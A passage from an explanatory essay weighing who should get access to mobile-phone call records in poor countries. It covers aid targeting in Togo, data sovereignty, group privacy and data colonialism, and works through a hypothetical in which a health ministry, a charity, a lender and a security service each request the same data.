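If only rich countries and large firms can use these tools, poor people will bear the risks of profiling and miss the benefits. Keeping phone data from aid programmes also harms people. In rural Togo, choosing whole districts by average wealth would have missed more of the poor than a model using phone data did. Supporters of wider access therefore want to give poorer countries data, computing power and trained staff.

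Advocates of data sovereignty reply that a country should decide what happens to data about its people, and should not have to send that data abroad to get help. This addresses the imbalance between a poor state and a foreign company, but does less to protect citizens from their own state. ICTworks' *6 African Governments Are Conducting Illegal Digital Surveillance of Citizens* (2022) describes governments using surveillance against journalists, opposition politicians and activists. Trusts or cooperatives could hold data on a community's behalf instead, but the Togolese interviews suggest they would need strict limits on what neighbours can see.

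Linnet Taylor and Luciano Floridi, who edited the book *Group Privacy* (2017) with Bart van der Sloot, argue that protecting individuals is not enough. Floridi compares most people to sardines, which may each think the net is meant to catch them when it is meant to catch the shoal. A map that names nobody can still show an army which valley the members of an ethnic group have fled to. Consent and anonymity do not remove this danger, because the map would be almost as accurate if one person's record were left out. It is hard to decide who should speak for a group, especially when an algorithm has created it and its members do not know they belong.

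In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call the wider pattern data colonialism. They argue that companies now treat human life as a free raw material, much as colonial powers treated land. The comparison usefully draws attention to who profits. Under their theory, a cash programme could count as data colonialism if a foreign firm kept the data and the model. But copying a record does not take it away from its owner as seizing land does, and colonial rule involved violence that data collection usually does not. The theory is also little help to a minister choosing between an imperfect phone model and no payments.

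The African Union's Data Policy Framework, which its member states endorsed in 2022, tries to combine these aims. It calls on states to set up independent data protection authorities and adopt compatible laws so that data can move within Africa, and it is cautious about strict requirements to store data domestically, but it is not binding. Bua (2026), in *Africa's Digital Economy Is Expanding Faster than Its Privacy Protections*, writes for the campaign group Unwanted Witness that safeguards are struggling to keep up with mobile money, digital lending and online public services. Wider access is therefore safest where a country already has a working regulator, although the countries with the greatest need often lack one.

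### One phone company, four requests

Suppose a phone company in a poor country holds call records for 10 million subscribers, and four organisations ask to use them:

| Applicant | Least it needs | Cost of an error | Who can appeal | What limits function creep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry, during an epidemic | Number of journeys between districts | Supplies go to the wrong district | District health officials | No individual records leave the company, and sharing ends with the epidemic |
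| Charity paying the poor | A yes or no for each applicant | A poor family gets nothing | Applicants, through a home visit | Scores only for applicants, deleted after payment |
| Lender | A score for each applicant | A refusal, or a debt the borrower can't repay | Applicants, to the lender and then a regulator | A licence for lending only, with no access to contacts |
| Security service | Records of a named suspect | Surveillance or arrest of an innocent person | Almost nobody, unless the service must tell them later | A warrant, a log of searches and an outside inspector |

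The health ministry has the strongest claim because it needs no information about individuals. It might ask for individual records to trace infections, but in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, a mast covering 3 square kilometres would have 15,000 people in its area, all of them possible contacts. The company should withhold very small counts of journeys, since one person may have made all of them.

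A promise to use data for only one purpose is not enough to prevent other uses. Singapore told users of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app that the data were only for tracing, then disclosed in January 2021 that the police could obtain them. The next month, Parliament passed a law limiting police access to serious crimes. Fear of such changes can weaken a health programme. *Political views and organizational distrust affect rural residents' willingness to share* found that, in autumn 2020, only about a quarter of rural patients surveyed in Pennsylvania would share their phone's location with public health staff, and 44% worried about other uses.

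The charity's errors are serious but easier to correct, because a family the model misses can still ask for a visit if the charity budgets for one. People without phones could ask too. The phone company can run the charity's model itself, as operators did in Bangladesh, so the logs never leave its computers. The message telling someone she will be paid should not be visible to everyone who shares her phone.

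The lender can ask each applicant for consent, but somebody who urgently needs money may feel unable to refuse. The lender may also misjudge many reliable people. In the South American trial, at least three-quarters of the people whom the model rated riskiest paid their bills. A lender with access to an applicant's contacts could also threaten those people. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner fined a company behind two loan apps for sending threatening messages to people whose details it had obtained from others. For the Togolese villagers, such a message to a neighbour could be worse than being refused the loan.

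Whether the security service should get access depends on whether it has a suspect. If it does, a judge can weigh the evidence against that person. If it wants all 10 million records to search for plotters, there is no such evidence to weigh. Plotters are also so rare that even a model that is right 99% of the time would wrongly flag about 100,000 people. Most of them would never learn why officers had investigated them, so they could not appeal.

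Each proposal fits some of these requests better than others. Supervised access suits the ministry and the charity, licensing suits the lender, warrants suit a search for a named suspect, and a ban suits the search of everyone. Extra money and training would matter most to the ministry, which might otherwise have to hand the data to a foreign firm.

None of these rules works if one applicant can get the data through another. The lender would be interested in a wealth score that the charity commissions for every subscriber, and the security service would be interested in the ministry's archive. The company can reduce this risk by scoring only people who apply and deleting old call records. Deletion would affect the charity little, because in Togo phone data that were 18 months old had lost most of their advantage over choosing recipients by area. It would affect the police more, since they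 sometimes need old records to solve a crime or clear a suspect.
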